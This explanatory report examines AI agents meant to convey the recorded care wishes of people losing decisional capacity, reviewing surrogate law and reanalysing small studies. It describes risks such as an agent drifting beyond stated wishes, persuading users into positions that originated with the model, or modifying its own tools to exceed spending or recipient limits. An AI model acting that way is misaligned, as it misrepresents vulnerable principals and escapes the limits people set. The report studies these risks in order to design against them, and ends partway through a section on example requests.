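# Bounded AI agents that act for people who are losing decisional capacity

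## What is decisional capacity, and who acts for a person who has lost it?

Decisional capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Dementia, stroke, delirium and injury can take it away, and then someone else has to decide about the person's medical care, money and home. Law and medicine provide several ways to arrange this, nearly all of which rely on a trusted person who is available and willing. A few researchers have recently asked whether an AI agent (software built on a language model that can look things up, answer questions and carry out tasks for a user) could do part of the work, within limits the person set beforehand.

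In an invented but ordinary case, a retired bus driver of 74 has just learned that he has early Alzheimer's disease. He is a widower without children, his brother is dead, and the person who knows him best is a neighbour with a key to his flat. Over the next several years, somebody will have to decide whether he has a heart valve replaced, who pays his bills, whether to sell the flat to pay for a care home, and whether a hospital should put him on a ventilator. He could make most of these decisions himself today, but he may not be able to when they arise.

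### Judging capacity

Capacity is specific to each decision, so the bus driver's diagnosis does not mean he can no longer decide anything. In GeriPal's *Caring for the Unrepresented*, a podcast episode with three geriatric clinicians, the host Eric Widera gave the example of a patient who can choose a surrogate (a human who decides for someone lacking capacity) but cannot decide about a heart valve procedure. Timothy Farrell, who chairs the ethics committee of the American Geriatrics Society, agreed and added that, as he understands it, people can still name a surrogate even with fairly significant cognitive impairment. The bus driver may therefore still be able to appoint his neighbour when he can no longer consent to surgery.

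Capacity also comes and goes. Trauma, delirium and stroke can each cause temporary incapacity, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), a review of how people decide for others. Two British studies allowed for this when they asked patients to take part in research, following the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the statute on incapacity in England and Wales. In the intensive care study *The value of uncertainty in critical illness*, the researchers assumed that a patient had capacity unless something showed otherwise, looked for times when it might be present and explored ways to improve it. *Understanding the Models of Community Hospital rehabilitation Activity (MoCHA)* included people with dementia or delirium. The researchers planned to ask ward staff when a person was likely to be most alert, then explain the study and see whether the person understood,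 since someone with dementia might or might not have capacity.

Joseph Dixon, a palliative care doctor, said on GeriPal that he often sees colleagues skip the capacity assessment because a patient is hard of hearing, speaks another language or looks old. Real incapacity is also common. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when key medical decisions were due, and reviews in which around 40 to 45 percent of psychiatric inpatients did.

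### The existing instruments

The driver could start with an advance directive, a document in which a person who is still capable says who should later make decisions for them and how. In the United States it usually consists of a living will, which records wishes about life-sustaining treatment, and a durable power of attorney for health care, which names a proxy (*Quarter of elderly lack decision-making capacity at death*, Spokane Journal of Business).

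The weakness of a directive is that its writer has to guess what will happen. Alex Smith, Widera's co-host, said that the one he completed with a lawyer during estate planning came down to a yes-or-no question about whether he would want to be kept alive as a "vegetable". Widera described a harder case: a 70-year-old on a ventilator, perhaps with chronic lung disease, who has refused machines in the event of an irreversible condition. The doctors do not yet know whether this condition is irreversible, so they cannot tell whether the directive applies, even though it is valid. Directives also become outdated. In I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults*, Farrell said that some of his patients filled theirs out ten years ago and named a spouse who has since died.

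Advance care planning is the conversation that should come before an advance directive. A patient discusses goals and values with health professionals and works out preferences for future care, which may or may not be recorded in a written directive. The conversation can in principle resolve some of the vagueness, since a doctor can ask what the patient means by "machines", but many people never have it. Funer and Hempeler describe programmes to promote advance care planning as having a mixed record, with low uptake, shallow reflection, bad timing relative to the illness and inconsistent links to routine clinical care.

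A power of attorney gives authority to a person instead of recording instructions. The principal (the person for whom someone acts) appoints an attorney, who need not be a lawyer. An ordinary power of attorney lapses when the principal loses capacity, which is when the driver would need it. Legislatures have created a form that survives incapacity, called "durable" in American law and "lasting" in English and Singaporean law. It can cover money as well as care, sometimes through separate documents. The driver could appoint his neighbour tomorrow if the neighbour agrees.

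If the driver appoints nobody, many American states turn to his next of kin. Dixon told I.M. Matters that the typical order is spouse, then adult children, then more distant relatives. Some states exclude everyone who is not on that list. In those states an estranged cousin might have standing, but the neighbour would not, however well he knew the driver.

If no one on the list can be found, a court can appoint a guardian (called a "conservator" in some states). The trade article *Court-Appointed Guardians for Unrepresented Patients* describes this as a last resort for adults who have named neither a health care proxy nor an attorney. Heather Connors, director of the Center for Guardianship Excellence, warns in the article that a guardian may not know the person's wishes, so the person may receive care they would not have chosen. Connors and her colleagues surveyed 81 clinicians and 23 guardians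 in Massachusetts about adults with no one to represent them. According to the article, 66 percent of these adults stayed longer in hospital and 52 percent waited longer for palliative care. The survey covered only professionals in one state, so it is better evidence that delay is a familiar problem than of the problem's exact size.

Guardianship is also the most drastic instrument, because it can take away a person's right to make decisions about their own life. The singer Britney Spears, for example, spent 13 years under a conservatorship before a court ended it in 2021. There is little information on how well guardianship works. The National Center on Elder Abuse calls it both a remedy for elder abuse and a source of it, and notes that most states do not know how many adults are under guardianship. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts estimated in 2011 that there may be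 1.5 million such adults nationwide.

Supported decision-making leaves decisions with the person and gives them help in making them. In an article for the Penn Memory Center, a dementia clinic and research group in Philadelphia, Meghan McCarthy describes a woman with mild cognitive impairment who draws up an agreement with her niece, under which a relative comes on the first Saturday of each month to help with bills and medicines. The arrangement suits people with what the Penn group calls marginal capacity, who are slower, make more errors or struggle to hold several facts in mind, but can decide with help. The two sides can change the agreement as the illness progresses, and many states now have laws that let a bank or a doctor rely on decisions made this way.

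For the bus driver this is probably the best option for the next year or two. But he needs a supporter who is, in the words of the Penn physician Jason Karlawish, "available, reliable and trustworthy", and he has at most one candidate. It also stops working once he cannot make a given decision even with help, and somebody else then has to make it for him.

### How surrogates are meant to decide

Surrogates make decisions under two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate makes the decision the person would make in the present circumstances if able. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the person most, judged by what a reasonable person would want in that situation.

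Funer and Hempeler put these standards in order. A surrogate first looks for what the patient said about the treatment, in a directive or during advance care planning. If there is no such statement, the surrogate works out a presumed preference from the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. The surrogate turns to best interests last, when the patient never had capacity or nobody knows anything about the patient.

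Explicit statements come first for two reasons. They are better evidence, which surrogates need because they misjudge a relative's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. The second reason doesn't depend on accuracy. Funer and Hempeler take it from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a directive is an act of self-determination as well as evidence of what the person would choose. The driver makes a choice about his own body when he writes that he refuses a ventilator, but not when his neighbour infers the refusal from the driver's dislike of hospitals, even if the inference is correct.

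In practice, the standards overlap. An ex-wife, a landlord or an estranged son may never have discussed ventilators with the patient and so cannot honestly say what the patient would have chosen. Widera thinks such people can still describe what mattered to the patient, so that a best-interests decision relies less on an institution's guess. That seems right, and it is a reason to look for acquaintances even where the law would not let them decide.

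### People without a surrogate

Geriatricians used to call people in the driver's likely future position "unbefriended". The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) replaced the word with "unrepresented", partly because some patients found the old one hurtful. An unrepresented person lacks capacity to consent to a particular treatment, has no relevant advance directive (nor the capacity to create one) and has no surrogate. The driver has no directive or surrogate but still has capacity. Farrell told I.M. Matters that many older Americans are in the same position and would become unrepresented if they lost capacity.

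One estimate is that 70,000 to 330,000 older adults in the United States are already in this position. I.M. Matters prints the range without a source. Dixon, first author of the society's statement, said on GeriPal that the range appears in the statement's introduction and comes from papers his group had reviewed. He did not name the papers, and he said that nobody can say definitively how many people there are. The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom. The safest reading is that it spans other people's estimates, made at different times and perhaps of different groups.

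Counts from particular settings vary just as much. Farrell et al., in *Clinical Gerontologist*, cite a 2006 study in which 16 percent of intensive care patients were unrepresented, and a 2003 report by Naomi Karp and Erica Wood for the American Bar Association that put the figure at 4 percent in long-term care. *Medical Decision-Making Practices for Unrepresented Residents in Nursing Homes* (2022) reviewed the records of all 433 residents of three nursing homes in Georgia and found four who were unrepresented, or 1 percent. None of the homes had a written policy for such residents. Usually the resident's physician decided, or the staff discussed the decision as a team.

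Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Going it Alone* (Chamberlain, Baik and Estabrooks, 2018), a review of American and Canadian work, uses "unbefriended" for people with reduced capacity and no family or friends, who therefore need a public guardian. That group would include people who already have a guardian, but the American Geriatrics Society's definition excludes them. The review found little research in the United States and none in Canada.

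The count also depends on how hard staff search for a surrogate. Widera said that when colleagues describe a patient as having no surrogate, his team's social worker finds one perhaps 75 percent of the time. *Just a Face in the Crowd* (Finger, 2026) recounts a search for a nursing home resident's relatives. An internet search found a missing-person notice with the same unusual first name but a different surname. Staff then found a chart the resident had signed with that surname, and reached the family. Many hospitals have nobody with the time to do this. Finger, an ethics consultant in New York, adds that without a directive, emergency treatment is often aggressive by default, even for someone who has refused blood tests for years.

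Many more people are at risk of becoming unrepresented than are unrepresented now. *Terminology for “Elder Orphans” and Aging Well* cites an analysis of 6,680 older Americans living in the community. About 3 percent were isolated and had no known relative, surrogate or caregiver, and another 21 percent were at risk. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that 15 million Americans aged 50 or over had no spouse, partner or child in 2015. Most of these people have capacity, and some have close friends, so the figures indicate how many could become unrepresented, not how many already are.

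### Bounded agents, advocate agents and AI proxies

The driver has a few good years in which to say what he wants, and perhaps nobody to repeat it later. An AI agent might fill this gap. *Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of such an agent into three periods. In the first, the person has capacity and can still correct the agent. In the second, the post-capacity period, the person is alive but lacks capacity for the decisions at issue. The third begins at death. Research on agents that stand in for people has mostly concerned the third period, with chatbots that imitate the dead for the bereaved, and the paper argues that the second needs separate study. An error in the second period can still hurt the person, who may no longer be able to notice or correct it.

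The first two periods can overlap, and a person can move back from the second to the first, because capacity is specific to each decision and can return. On Tuesday morning, the driver might be in the first period for choosing a surrogate and in the second for deciding about the heart valve.

A bounded agent is an AI agent whose principal has limited in advance its tasks, recipients, duration and power to change its own behaviour. An advocate agent is a bounded agent that states and supports the principal's recorded wishes but does not make the decision. An AI proxy makes the decision itself, with or without human approval. If the hospital asked about the ventilator, an advocate agent would show whoever is deciding what the driver said about it, with the date and context, whereas an AI proxy would answer yes or no.

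This difference matters more for the driver than for someone with a large family. An advocate agent could keep him from ending up like the nursing home resident about whom nobody knows anything, but it would not give him a surrogate, so a doctor, a guardian or the neighbour would still have to decide. An AI proxy would be his surrogate, if the law allowed it. Funer and Hempeler report one such proposal, in which an "autonomy algorithm" trained on health records and social media would have the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

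The advocate agent is also only a research proposal. *Acts of Configuration* rests on one workshop of two and a half hours with 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, who had tried a prototype and then discussed how they would configure an agent to act for them after they lost capacity. Six of the 15 could not identify a human proxy they trusted. Sim and colleagues present the results as qualitative insight and make no statistical claim. *Generative AI in the care of older adults*, a position statement that went through the American Geriatrics Society's committees in March 2026, cautions that training data may underrepresent conversations about the goals of care and consent from people whose capacity is in doubt. An advocate agent would have to handle such conversations.

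## What did people want from an agent they trained to speak for them?

The direct evidence comes from two small groups. In Singapore, 15 people trained a prototype called ACPAgent to make resuscitation decisions for them. In the United States, 34 people, some with memory problems, looked only at storyboards about imaginary agents.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore experiment, which consisted of four workshops of three or four people each. The participants were 41 to 68 years old, and most had a degree and a job. They had answered social media posters aimed at people with experience of life-limiting illness. Thirteen had a close relative or friend with such an illness, and six had such an illness themselves, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most people their age.

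### Training the prototype

Each participant began by picking the daily activities that mattered to them, such as exercise or time with loved ones, and choosing goals from a list of seven that often come up in care planning, such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. They also weighed a longer life against pain and against cost, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

They then worked through five scenarios, each ending with the question of whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. In the first, the participant has a sudden but treatable illness. In the second, cancer has spread and is incurable, but the participant still feels fairly well and has a year or two to live. In the third, the participant is bedbound after chemotherapy. In the fourth, the participant is in a nursing home after a long period of dependence, and the costs are mounting. In the last,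 the participant has weeks to live and is barely conscious, and the relatives disagree about CPR.

In each round, participants read the scenario, chose yes or no, and typed a reason before clicking a button to see what the agent recommended. They then told the agent whether they agreed and what it had missed, and could adjust their preferences before the next round. The researchers fixed this order to reduce the risk that people would simply defer to the agent. The order also provides a record of what each person wanted before the agent could influence them.

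Participants "trained" the agent only in a loose sense, because nothing they did changed the model it ran on, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The software inserted their answers into a fixed template and sent the result to GPT-4o as a prompt. The template, which Sim and colleagues print in an appendix, has slots for the participant's activities, goals and two scale settings, and for the text of the current scenario. Others hold the participant's decision in the previous round, the reason for it, whether they agreed with the agent's last recommendation, and any feedback. There is no slot for the participant's answer to the current scenario, so the agent had to infer it.

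The researchers prompted GPT-4o to reply in under 300 words, with a recommendation beginning "I think you would choose", the reasons for it and a bare yes or no. They also told it that it had long-term memory and should learn across rounds, but this was not really true, because the template included decisions and feedback from only one earlier round. In the fifth scenario, the agent had the participant's fourth answer but not the first three. The researchers told participants about this limit.

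In a worked example in the appendix, an invented user wants time with her grandchildren, wants to avoid pain and has refused CPR in the first scenario. In the second, her cancer has become terminal, and GPT-4o concludes that she would refuse again and mentions the earlier refusal. That inference is reasonable given the prompt, but it is unclear how much the agent did beyond repeating her last answer.

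### What the 86.7 percent measures

Participants said they agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. Sim and colleagues call this surprising and treat it as support for giving AI a new role in care planning. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first made the opposite choice about CPR, then read the agent's reasoning and said its answer matched what they would want. The agent matched the participant's initial choice in 56 of 75 cases.

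The paper lists every participant's choice beside the agent's, so anyone can compare the agent with simpler methods. Of the figures below, Sim and colleagues report only the one in the first row. The rest are calculated from their list.

| What is counted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the agent after reading its answer | 65 of 75 | 86.7% |
| Agent's answer matched the participant's earlier choice | 56 of 75 | 74.7% |
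| Most common choice in each scenario matched the participant's | 53 of 75 | 70.7% |
| Rounds two to five: agent's answer matched | 44 of 60 | 73.3% |
| Rounds two to five: participant's previous answer matched | 43 of 60 | 71.7% |

The third row shows the score from giving everybody the most popular answer to each scenario, without using any information about the individual. This does almost as well as the agent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the popular answers are tested on the same 15 people they came from. If each person's own answers are excluded from the majority used to predict their choices, and ties are settled by a coin toss, the expected score falls to about 49 of 75, or 65 percent. The agent may have had a real advantage, but 15 people are too few to tell. Even if they were a random sample of some larger population, the 95 percent range around the agent's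 74.7 percent would run from roughly 64 to 85 percent.

The last two rows are more worrying. From the second round on, the agent repeated the participant's previous answer in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their answer between scenarios 17 times, and the agent gave the new answer twice. The agent did worst in the third round, whose scenario has the participant bedbound after chemotherapy. Seven people changed their answer there, six of them from wanting CPR to refusing it. The agent matched 8 of the 15 choices, whereas answering "no CPR" for everyone would have matched 12.

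In the first round the agent had no earlier answer to repeat, so it relied on the preferences and the scenario. It matched 12 of 15 choices, the same score it would have got by recommending CPR to everyone. It correctly predicted one refusal, from a 60-year-old woman, but missed two others and predicted a refusal for one person who chose CPR.

A language model may still be able to predict such decisions. The prompt gave GPT-4o the person's last answer and little else about how they decide, so it is not surprising that the model relied on that answer. A prompt containing every earlier round, or a newer model, might do better. But a convincing test would have to measure how well the model predicts decisions when people change their minds as their circumstances change, since a written form can already record an old answer.

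### Why agreement is a poor measure of fidelity

Three of the nine reversals came from a 51-year-old man who had never heard of advance care planning before the workshop. In the last three rounds he refused CPR, then wanted it, then refused it. Each time the agent recommended the opposite, which was what he had chosen in the round before, and each time he said that its recommendation matched what he would want. The agent therefore had a perfect agreement score with him, even though its last three recommendations contradicted his own choices.

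He may have found the agent's reasons better than his own, in which case the exercise helped him reach a more considered view. Sim and colleagues lean towards this explanation and compare the agent's reasoning to a mirror for reflection. He may also have deferred to fluent writing that quoted his values back to him, or just have been polite. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by showing some participants an equally fluent argument for the other answer to see whether they agree with that too, or by asking them again a week later without the agent.

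Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, has since been more cautious than the paper's abstract. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, he warns against treating 86.7 percent agreement as a measure of success, because it could also come from acquiescence, people's tendency to trust automated advice, or "simply an agreeable model". He also worries that a person may adopt the agent's phrasing and, with it, a position that came from the model.

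This worry is hard to dismiss because the paper's title comes from a participant who was praising the agent for just this. The 60-year-old woman said she did not know how to speak for herself and that the agent had given her words for what she was feeling. Her praise seems deserved, since she refused CPR in all five scenarios before seeing any recommendation and the agent agreed every time, so it gave her language for a view she already held. The man with three reversals may have got both his view and his language from the agent.

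The difference between agreement and a match is crucial for an agent meant to act after its principal has lost capacity, because agreement requires a person who can read the recommendation and accept or reject it. Had the 51-year-old been unconscious in those last three scenarios, he could not have come to agree with the agent, and it would have told the hospital the opposite of what he had chosen.

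Representational fidelity is how closely what an agent conveys matches what the principal expressed. Even the 74.7 percent match does not quite measure this, because ACPAgent predicted new answers instead of conveying recorded ones, which makes it closer to an AI proxy than to an advocate agent. The researchers could have measured fidelity by comparing the agent's written explanations with what participants had typed and counting omissions, distortions and additions. They did not do this, but when participants disagreed with the agent, they said it was because it had overlooked things like their family's feelings, the financial burden or the realistic chances of recovery.

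The 74.7 percent is not comparable to the accuracy of human surrogates, who get about two-thirds of hypothetical cases right. ACPAgent had received the person's answer to a very similar question a few minutes earlier, whereas a surrogate in those studies normally has to rely on years of acquaintance.

### What participants wanted changed

After the five rounds, each group discussed the prototype, and the most common request was for more information. A 62-year-old woman wanted the agent to describe the suffering in each scenario, because otherwise she assumed that CPR would return her to normal and said yes. She would say no if it would leave her on a tube in intensive care until she died. Others wanted to know what kind of stroke a scenario involved, or how much the treatment would cost and what subsidies were available.

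An agent could supply some of this, such as survival rates after CPR and hospital price lists. But nobody can tell a healthy person how much pain they will feel in an illness they don't yet have. Sim and colleagues think participants expected a computer to remove uncertainty that they would have accepted from a human facilitator, and that designers would have to correct this expectation. That seems right, particularly because a language model can easily produce a confident forecast when asked for one.

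Participants also disliked having to choose between yes and no. One man said his real answer was yes with conditions, or no with conditions. Another suggested that the agent display something like 60 percent yes and 40 percent no. Percentages would show doubt, but they would be less useful to a doctor than conditions. A doctor given the answer "Yes, if I am likely to recognise my family afterwards" would know which facts to establish. A 60 percent preference for CPR wouldn't provide that guidance, and it is hard to say what the number would mean.

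A 45-year-old widow chose CPR in four of the five scenarios. She knew that it often fails. While talking about her husband's death, she explained that she wanted it mainly so that her children would know someone had tried and would not feel guilty. A doctor who saw only "yes to CPR" might conclude that she wanted to live as long as possible. If the doctor also saw her reason, the conversation with her children might go quite differently.

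Two men complained that the agent was too compliant. One, aged 54, wanted it to challenge him and help him analyze the scenarios. He had chosen CPR all five times and the agent had said yes each time, so his results were among the best on the study's main measure. His complaint suggests that agreement doesn't always make an agent useful while the person is still working out what they want. An agent that questions the person during training may score worse on agreement but leave a better record. It may also have more influence over what goes into that record, the problem Choo raises.

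Besides the quality of the agent's answers, people's trust depended on how it was tested, whether another person was involved, and who ran it. The agent had once recommended CPR for a 41-year-old woman after she refused it. She said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent. She also wanted another person to witness the process, which felt cold with only her and the software. A 51-year-old man wanted to know who owned and ran the agent and what conflicts of interest they had.

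Participants differed most over how much power the agent should have. The woman of 62 preferred to have the agent decide, rather than a doctor, who she believed was legally bound to attempt CPR, or relatives who might want her kept alive no matter what. The man who had asked about ownership thought the decision too painful to leave to software, though he agreed with the agent in four of five scenarios. A man of 45 described something in between. His mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. He needed a reminder of what she had said, which an advocate agent could give. Sim and colleagues favour this advocate role over the others that participants imagined.

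### The agent they would configure

In *Acts of Configuration*, Sim and colleagues used slides to guide the same participants' discussion of the post-capacity period. Each slide presented a design choice from a framework for "generative ghosts", AI agents that represent people after death. One choice was whether the agent should start working while the person has capacity, after they lose it, or after they die.

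Most participants wanted the agent's contents to come from the person it would represent. A 68-year-old man said he would be the decision maker and would leave nothing to a third party. Others would accept help putting their wishes into words. A 47-year-old woman wanted to sit down with her mother and a facilitator, because she did not want to make decisions based only on what felt right to her as a daughter.

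People wanted to be able to revise the agent while they had capacity, and wanted it to stay unchanged after they lost capacity. Their main fear was what the researchers call interpretive drift, where an agent moves from a person's stated wishes to wishes it has inferred or extended. A 48-year-old man said he was asking the agent only "to make my decision", not to find the right one. He thought an agent that became wiser after he lost capacity would be worse, because he could no longer tell it when it was wrong.

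Participants also preferred one agent to several specialised ones, because they expected a family in a crisis to struggle with separate systems, repeated questions and conflicting answers. They cared little about the agent's appearance and often favoured a plainly artificial one, since a lifelike figure might lead people to expect too much of it. They wanted the agent to stop once it had conveyed the person's care preferences. A few could imagine archived messages for the bereaved, but one of them, the 45-year-old widow, insisted that this should be a separate product.

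Participants wanted a single agent with a narrow purpose, but they also wanted it to help with related matters such as powers of attorney, wills and digital accounts. Sim and colleagues call this adjacent use and found that people disagreed widely about its limits. If people rely on one agent to avoid conflicting answers, that agent would need to know about their money, their wills and their medical care.

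The demand for a fixed agent is also harder to meet than it sounds. In the first part of the workshop, these same participants changed their CPR decisions 17 times in response to new scenarios. The changes were not necessarily inconsistent, because a person with stable values can want CPR for a treatable infection and refuse it in the last weeks of life. An agent fixed on the "yes" from the first scenario would misrepresent that person in the last. The agent therefore has to keep each answer together with the circumstances in which the person gave it. If the real circumstances match none of those recorded, an agent that never infers anything can only report that there is no match.

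The reversals complicate first-party authorship. Suppose the 51-year-old had stopped after the fifth round and asked for the agent to be locked against further changes. Should it keep his own last answer, which was no, or the agent's yes, which he then accepted? He is in some sense the author of both. A careful record would list the two answers separately and show which came first, so that a doctor could see that he had wavered and what had changed his mind.

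The study is poor evidence of how popular a fixed agent would be among older Singaporeans, let alone elsewhere. The researchers had singled out the advocate as the most promising role before they analysed the discussion, and their slides supplied the choices that people responded to. Participants at first struggled to connect the agent with the time after death, and did so when a slide put the stages side by side. The researchers also report what "most participants" said or "participants preferred" without giving counts, and people in a group of four can influence each other. The study is better evidence that ordinary people can give intelligible reasons for wanting a fixed agent after an hour or two with a prototype.

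Silence is especially weak evidence in a group this small. Even if these 15 people had been chosen at random, which they were not, as many as 18 percent of the population they came from could hold an objection that none of them raised, at 95 percent confidence.

### Older Americans with and without memory problems

The Singapore study did not select participants for memory problems. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) studied a group closer to the people such an agent is for. They interviewed 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each with an older adult who had memory problems and a family caregiver. They recruited mostly at senior centres in poorer parts of an American city, partly because dementia is more common among people with low incomes and earlier design research had tended to overlook them.

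The study used a method called speed dating, in which participants react to a series of short illustrated stories about a possible technology. In one story, a woman with memory impairment tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off, and the agent interrupts to mention two more driving errors from the previous week. In another, an agent locks the front door when a man who has wandered off before tries to leave, then messages his wife. The researchers called the agent a "bot" because people with memory impairment had reacted badly to "AI" and "agent" in trials.

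The healthy participants wanted to control the agent, and they wanted it to stay in the background, do as it was told and act as a backup. Many did not want one yet, and some feared that accepting help with memory would make them more likely to develop dementia. Yet the agent they imagined needing later was one that already knew them intimately. Chang and colleagues call this a paradox, because an agent can hardly learn a person's habits over many years if the person refuses to use it until their abilities decline.

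Chang and colleagues report that participants with memory problems were more willing to adopt an agent and wanted it to assert control on their behalf. A 70-year-old woman imagined the agent giving information to her financial adviser, lawyer and doctors once she was "not there mentally anymore". She thought it should be part of her legal paperwork and that she would have to settle its instructions while she still had her faculties. A 69-year-old man pictured two family meetings, one for the relatives to sort out their feelings and a second, with the agent present, to agree on its instructions.

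The 70-year-old woman's wishes conflict less than they first seem to with the Singapore findings, where people wanted a fixed agent that repeats what they said. In her account, the advisers make the decisions, and the agent gives them what they need according to instructions she has left. Such an agent is more active than a stored document, but much closer to an advocate agent than to an AI proxy. An agent could in principle be both forceful, as she wanted, and faithful, as the Singapore participants wanted, by pressing a recorded wish on a reluctant family without adding to it.

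The main disagreement is over whether the agent should change as the person declines. Chang and colleagues suggest that its role should grow from tool to coach to advocate, while the Singapore participants wanted its development to stop when the person loses capacity. These proposals are compatible if the person authorises the larger role in advance and the agent takes it on without changing what it says, but they conflict if the agent decides for itself that the person has declined enough to need an advocate.

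The contrast between healthy and declining participants is also less secure than the paper suggests. The two groups saw different stories. Healthy people in trials could not relate to characters with memory impairment, so the researchers made every character in the healthy group's version healthy. Some of the difference in what people wanted may therefore come from the stories. The groups also overlapped. The study grouped participants by how they saw themselves, and seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems on a questionnaire. Only one participant in the study is listed as having a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

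The evidence that people want an advocate comes from only a few people. One of the strongest statements came from a healthy 73-year-old woman who was worried about a friend with memory problems. The friend's son and lawyer had changed the friend's will without asking her, and she was afraid to find another lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The woman thought that if an agent objected instead, the son could be angry with the agent rather than with his mother. A human advocate in the family could not offer this advantage. But it depends on the son believing that his mother did not tell the agent to object, and he may not believe that if she wrote its instructions.

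Storyboards bring out concerns like this one well because they give people a concrete situation to object to, but they are much worse at predicting what people will do. One healthy participant, also 73, described her mother-in-law, who at 92 had knocked off about four wing mirrors and kept driving until a mechanic refused to pass her car. The participant expected that she herself would notice when it was time to stop. She may be right, but her mother-in-law might have said the same at 73. People's predictions of how they will feel about an agent in ten years, with a failing memory, deserve similar caution. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that only long use of real systems would show how people behave.

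Also, no one in either study was interviewed after losing capacity. All the American participants with memory problems could still consent to an interview. They were interviewed together with their caregivers, several of whom wanted control of the agent because they felt responsible for what happened. One caregiver, aged 20, wanted to make the final choice himself. A mother who disagreed would have had to say so in front of the person looking after her. The frankest account of a family overriding an older woman's wishes came from a friend who was interviewed alone.

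## What may the agent do, and where does its authority end?

The workshop participants in Singapore wanted a limited agent, but they had very different limits in mind. Some imagined software that would help them think through a form, and others software that would overrule a doctor. Sim and colleagues placed these ideas on two axes taken from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, one for how much the agent does by itself and one for how much control people keep over the decision.

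### From elicitor to legal proxy

An elicitor has little autonomy and leaves people in control of decisions. It asks questions that help them work out what they want. The bus driver could use one this year to turn "I hate hospitals" into preferences a doctor can act on. An educational tool has equally little autonomy, but it ranks low on human control because no real decision depends on it. The driver could use one to practise making decisions about a hypothetical stroke or heart failure. A 67-year-old man in the workshops was sceptical of even this modest role. He pointed out that trained nurses lead care planning in Taiwan and doubted that software could guide people alone.

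Two kinds of AI proxy have much more autonomy. A proxy with human sign-off makes decisions that take effect once a person approves them. A legal proxy needs no approval, so a hospital would have to treat its refusal of a ventilator like a refusal from the neighbour, if he held the driver's power of attorney. The advocate agent, which speaks up for the person but leaves the decision to somebody else, has more autonomy than the tools and less than either proxy.

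Sim and colleagues think the advocate could become feasible in five to ten years. The legal proxy would first need new law, and they object to the elicitor and the proxy with sign-off because both depend on increasingly scarce human helpers. But the advocate also needs a human to make the decision. Its advantage is that this human doesn't have to know the person. A doctor who met the driver an hour ago can read what he said about ventilators, but can hardly judge whether a proxy's decision is the one he would have made.

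Human sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Nine times in the Singapore workshops, participants accepted a recommendation that contradicted the choice they had made for themselves minutes earlier. A tired doctor approving a decision about a stranger has less basis for questioning a fluent recommendation.

The same agent can also take several roles over time. Sim and colleagues suggest that it might start as an elicitor, become an educational partner and only later act as an advocate. The label "advocate" is therefore a poor guide to what the agent may do on a given day.

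### Repeating a wish and arguing for it

Sim and colleagues distinguish static from active advocacy. In static advocacy, the agent replays recorded preferences without adapting them, while in active advocacy it argues for the person and may evolve alongside them. Suppose the driver has recorded that he does not want a ventilator if doctors don't expect him to breathe on his own again, because his wife spent her last three weeks on one. A static advocate would show a doctor this statement with its date and his reason. If the doctor decided to ventilate him anyway, an active advocate would object.

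Arguing and evolving are separate powers, and the driver could grant one without the other. But arguing tends to lead to evolving, because an agent that keeps arguing may need answers the driver didn't leave. If the doctor replies that newer ventilators are much gentler, for example, the agent has to make up an answer the driver never gave. Two of the Singapore participants raised a version of this problem when they noted that medicine advances quickly enough to make a "terminal" prognosis out of date within months or years.

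The agent can do a lot to press the driver's case without making new arguments. It could repeat his statement, point out that the planned treatment conflicts with it, ask the doctor to write down why, and alert the neighbour. The driver could authorise each of these steps in advance, and none adds anything to what he said. If the agent starts adding its own arguments, being more persuasive probably makes it a worse advocate, because the doctor can no longer tell which arguments came from the driver.

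Some participants also wanted the agent to be neutral. A 54-year-old man said it should be unbiased and leave emotion out, and a 58-year-old woman thought it could serve as an independent assessor so that another participant's children would not bear responsibility for the decision. An advocate can't be neutral about whether to respect the person's wishes, but the agent has no inheritance to gain and can at least give the same words to everyone entitled to hear them.

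### The dimensions of scope

"Care planning" is too vague to limit what an agent may do. Setting several separate limits is more useful, as the driver might here.

| Limit | What it settles | The driver's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which matters the agent deals with | His medical care and where he lives |
| Action | What it may do about them | Quote his statements, point out conflicts, send alerts |
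| Recipient | Who may receive information | Doctors treating him, the senior nurse at his care home, the neighbour |
| Time | When it may act | While he lacks capacity for the decision at issue |
| Spending | How much of his money it may use | None |
| Inference | How far it may go beyond his words | It may show related statements but draw no conclusion from them |
| Self-modification | What it may change in its own records, instructions and tools | Nothing |

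An agent can keep to six of these limits and break the seventh. If it sends an accurate quotation about the driver's care to his estranged cousin, its only mistake is the recipient, but the driver might mind that more than a clumsy paraphrase sent to his doctor. A loose setting on one limit can also undermine a strict setting on another. An agent that may not spend money but may give itself new tools could add a payment tool, so the limit on self-modification protects all the others.

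Inference is the hardest to define. In *Acts of Configuration*, Sim and colleagues report that participants were happy for an agent to retrieve, communicate or reformulate what they had said. But reformulating involves some interpretation. If the driver said "no machines" and the agent tells the hospital that he declines mechanical ventilation, it has assumed that he did not also mean dialysis.

### Six requests

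Suppose five years have passed. The driver lives in a care home and can no longer make medical decisions. The neighbour is his attorney for health care, nobody has authority over his money, and his agent has the limits in the table.

When a hospital doctor asks what the patient said about ventilators, the agent answers with his exact words, the date and his reason. This answer is within every limit on the agent's authority.

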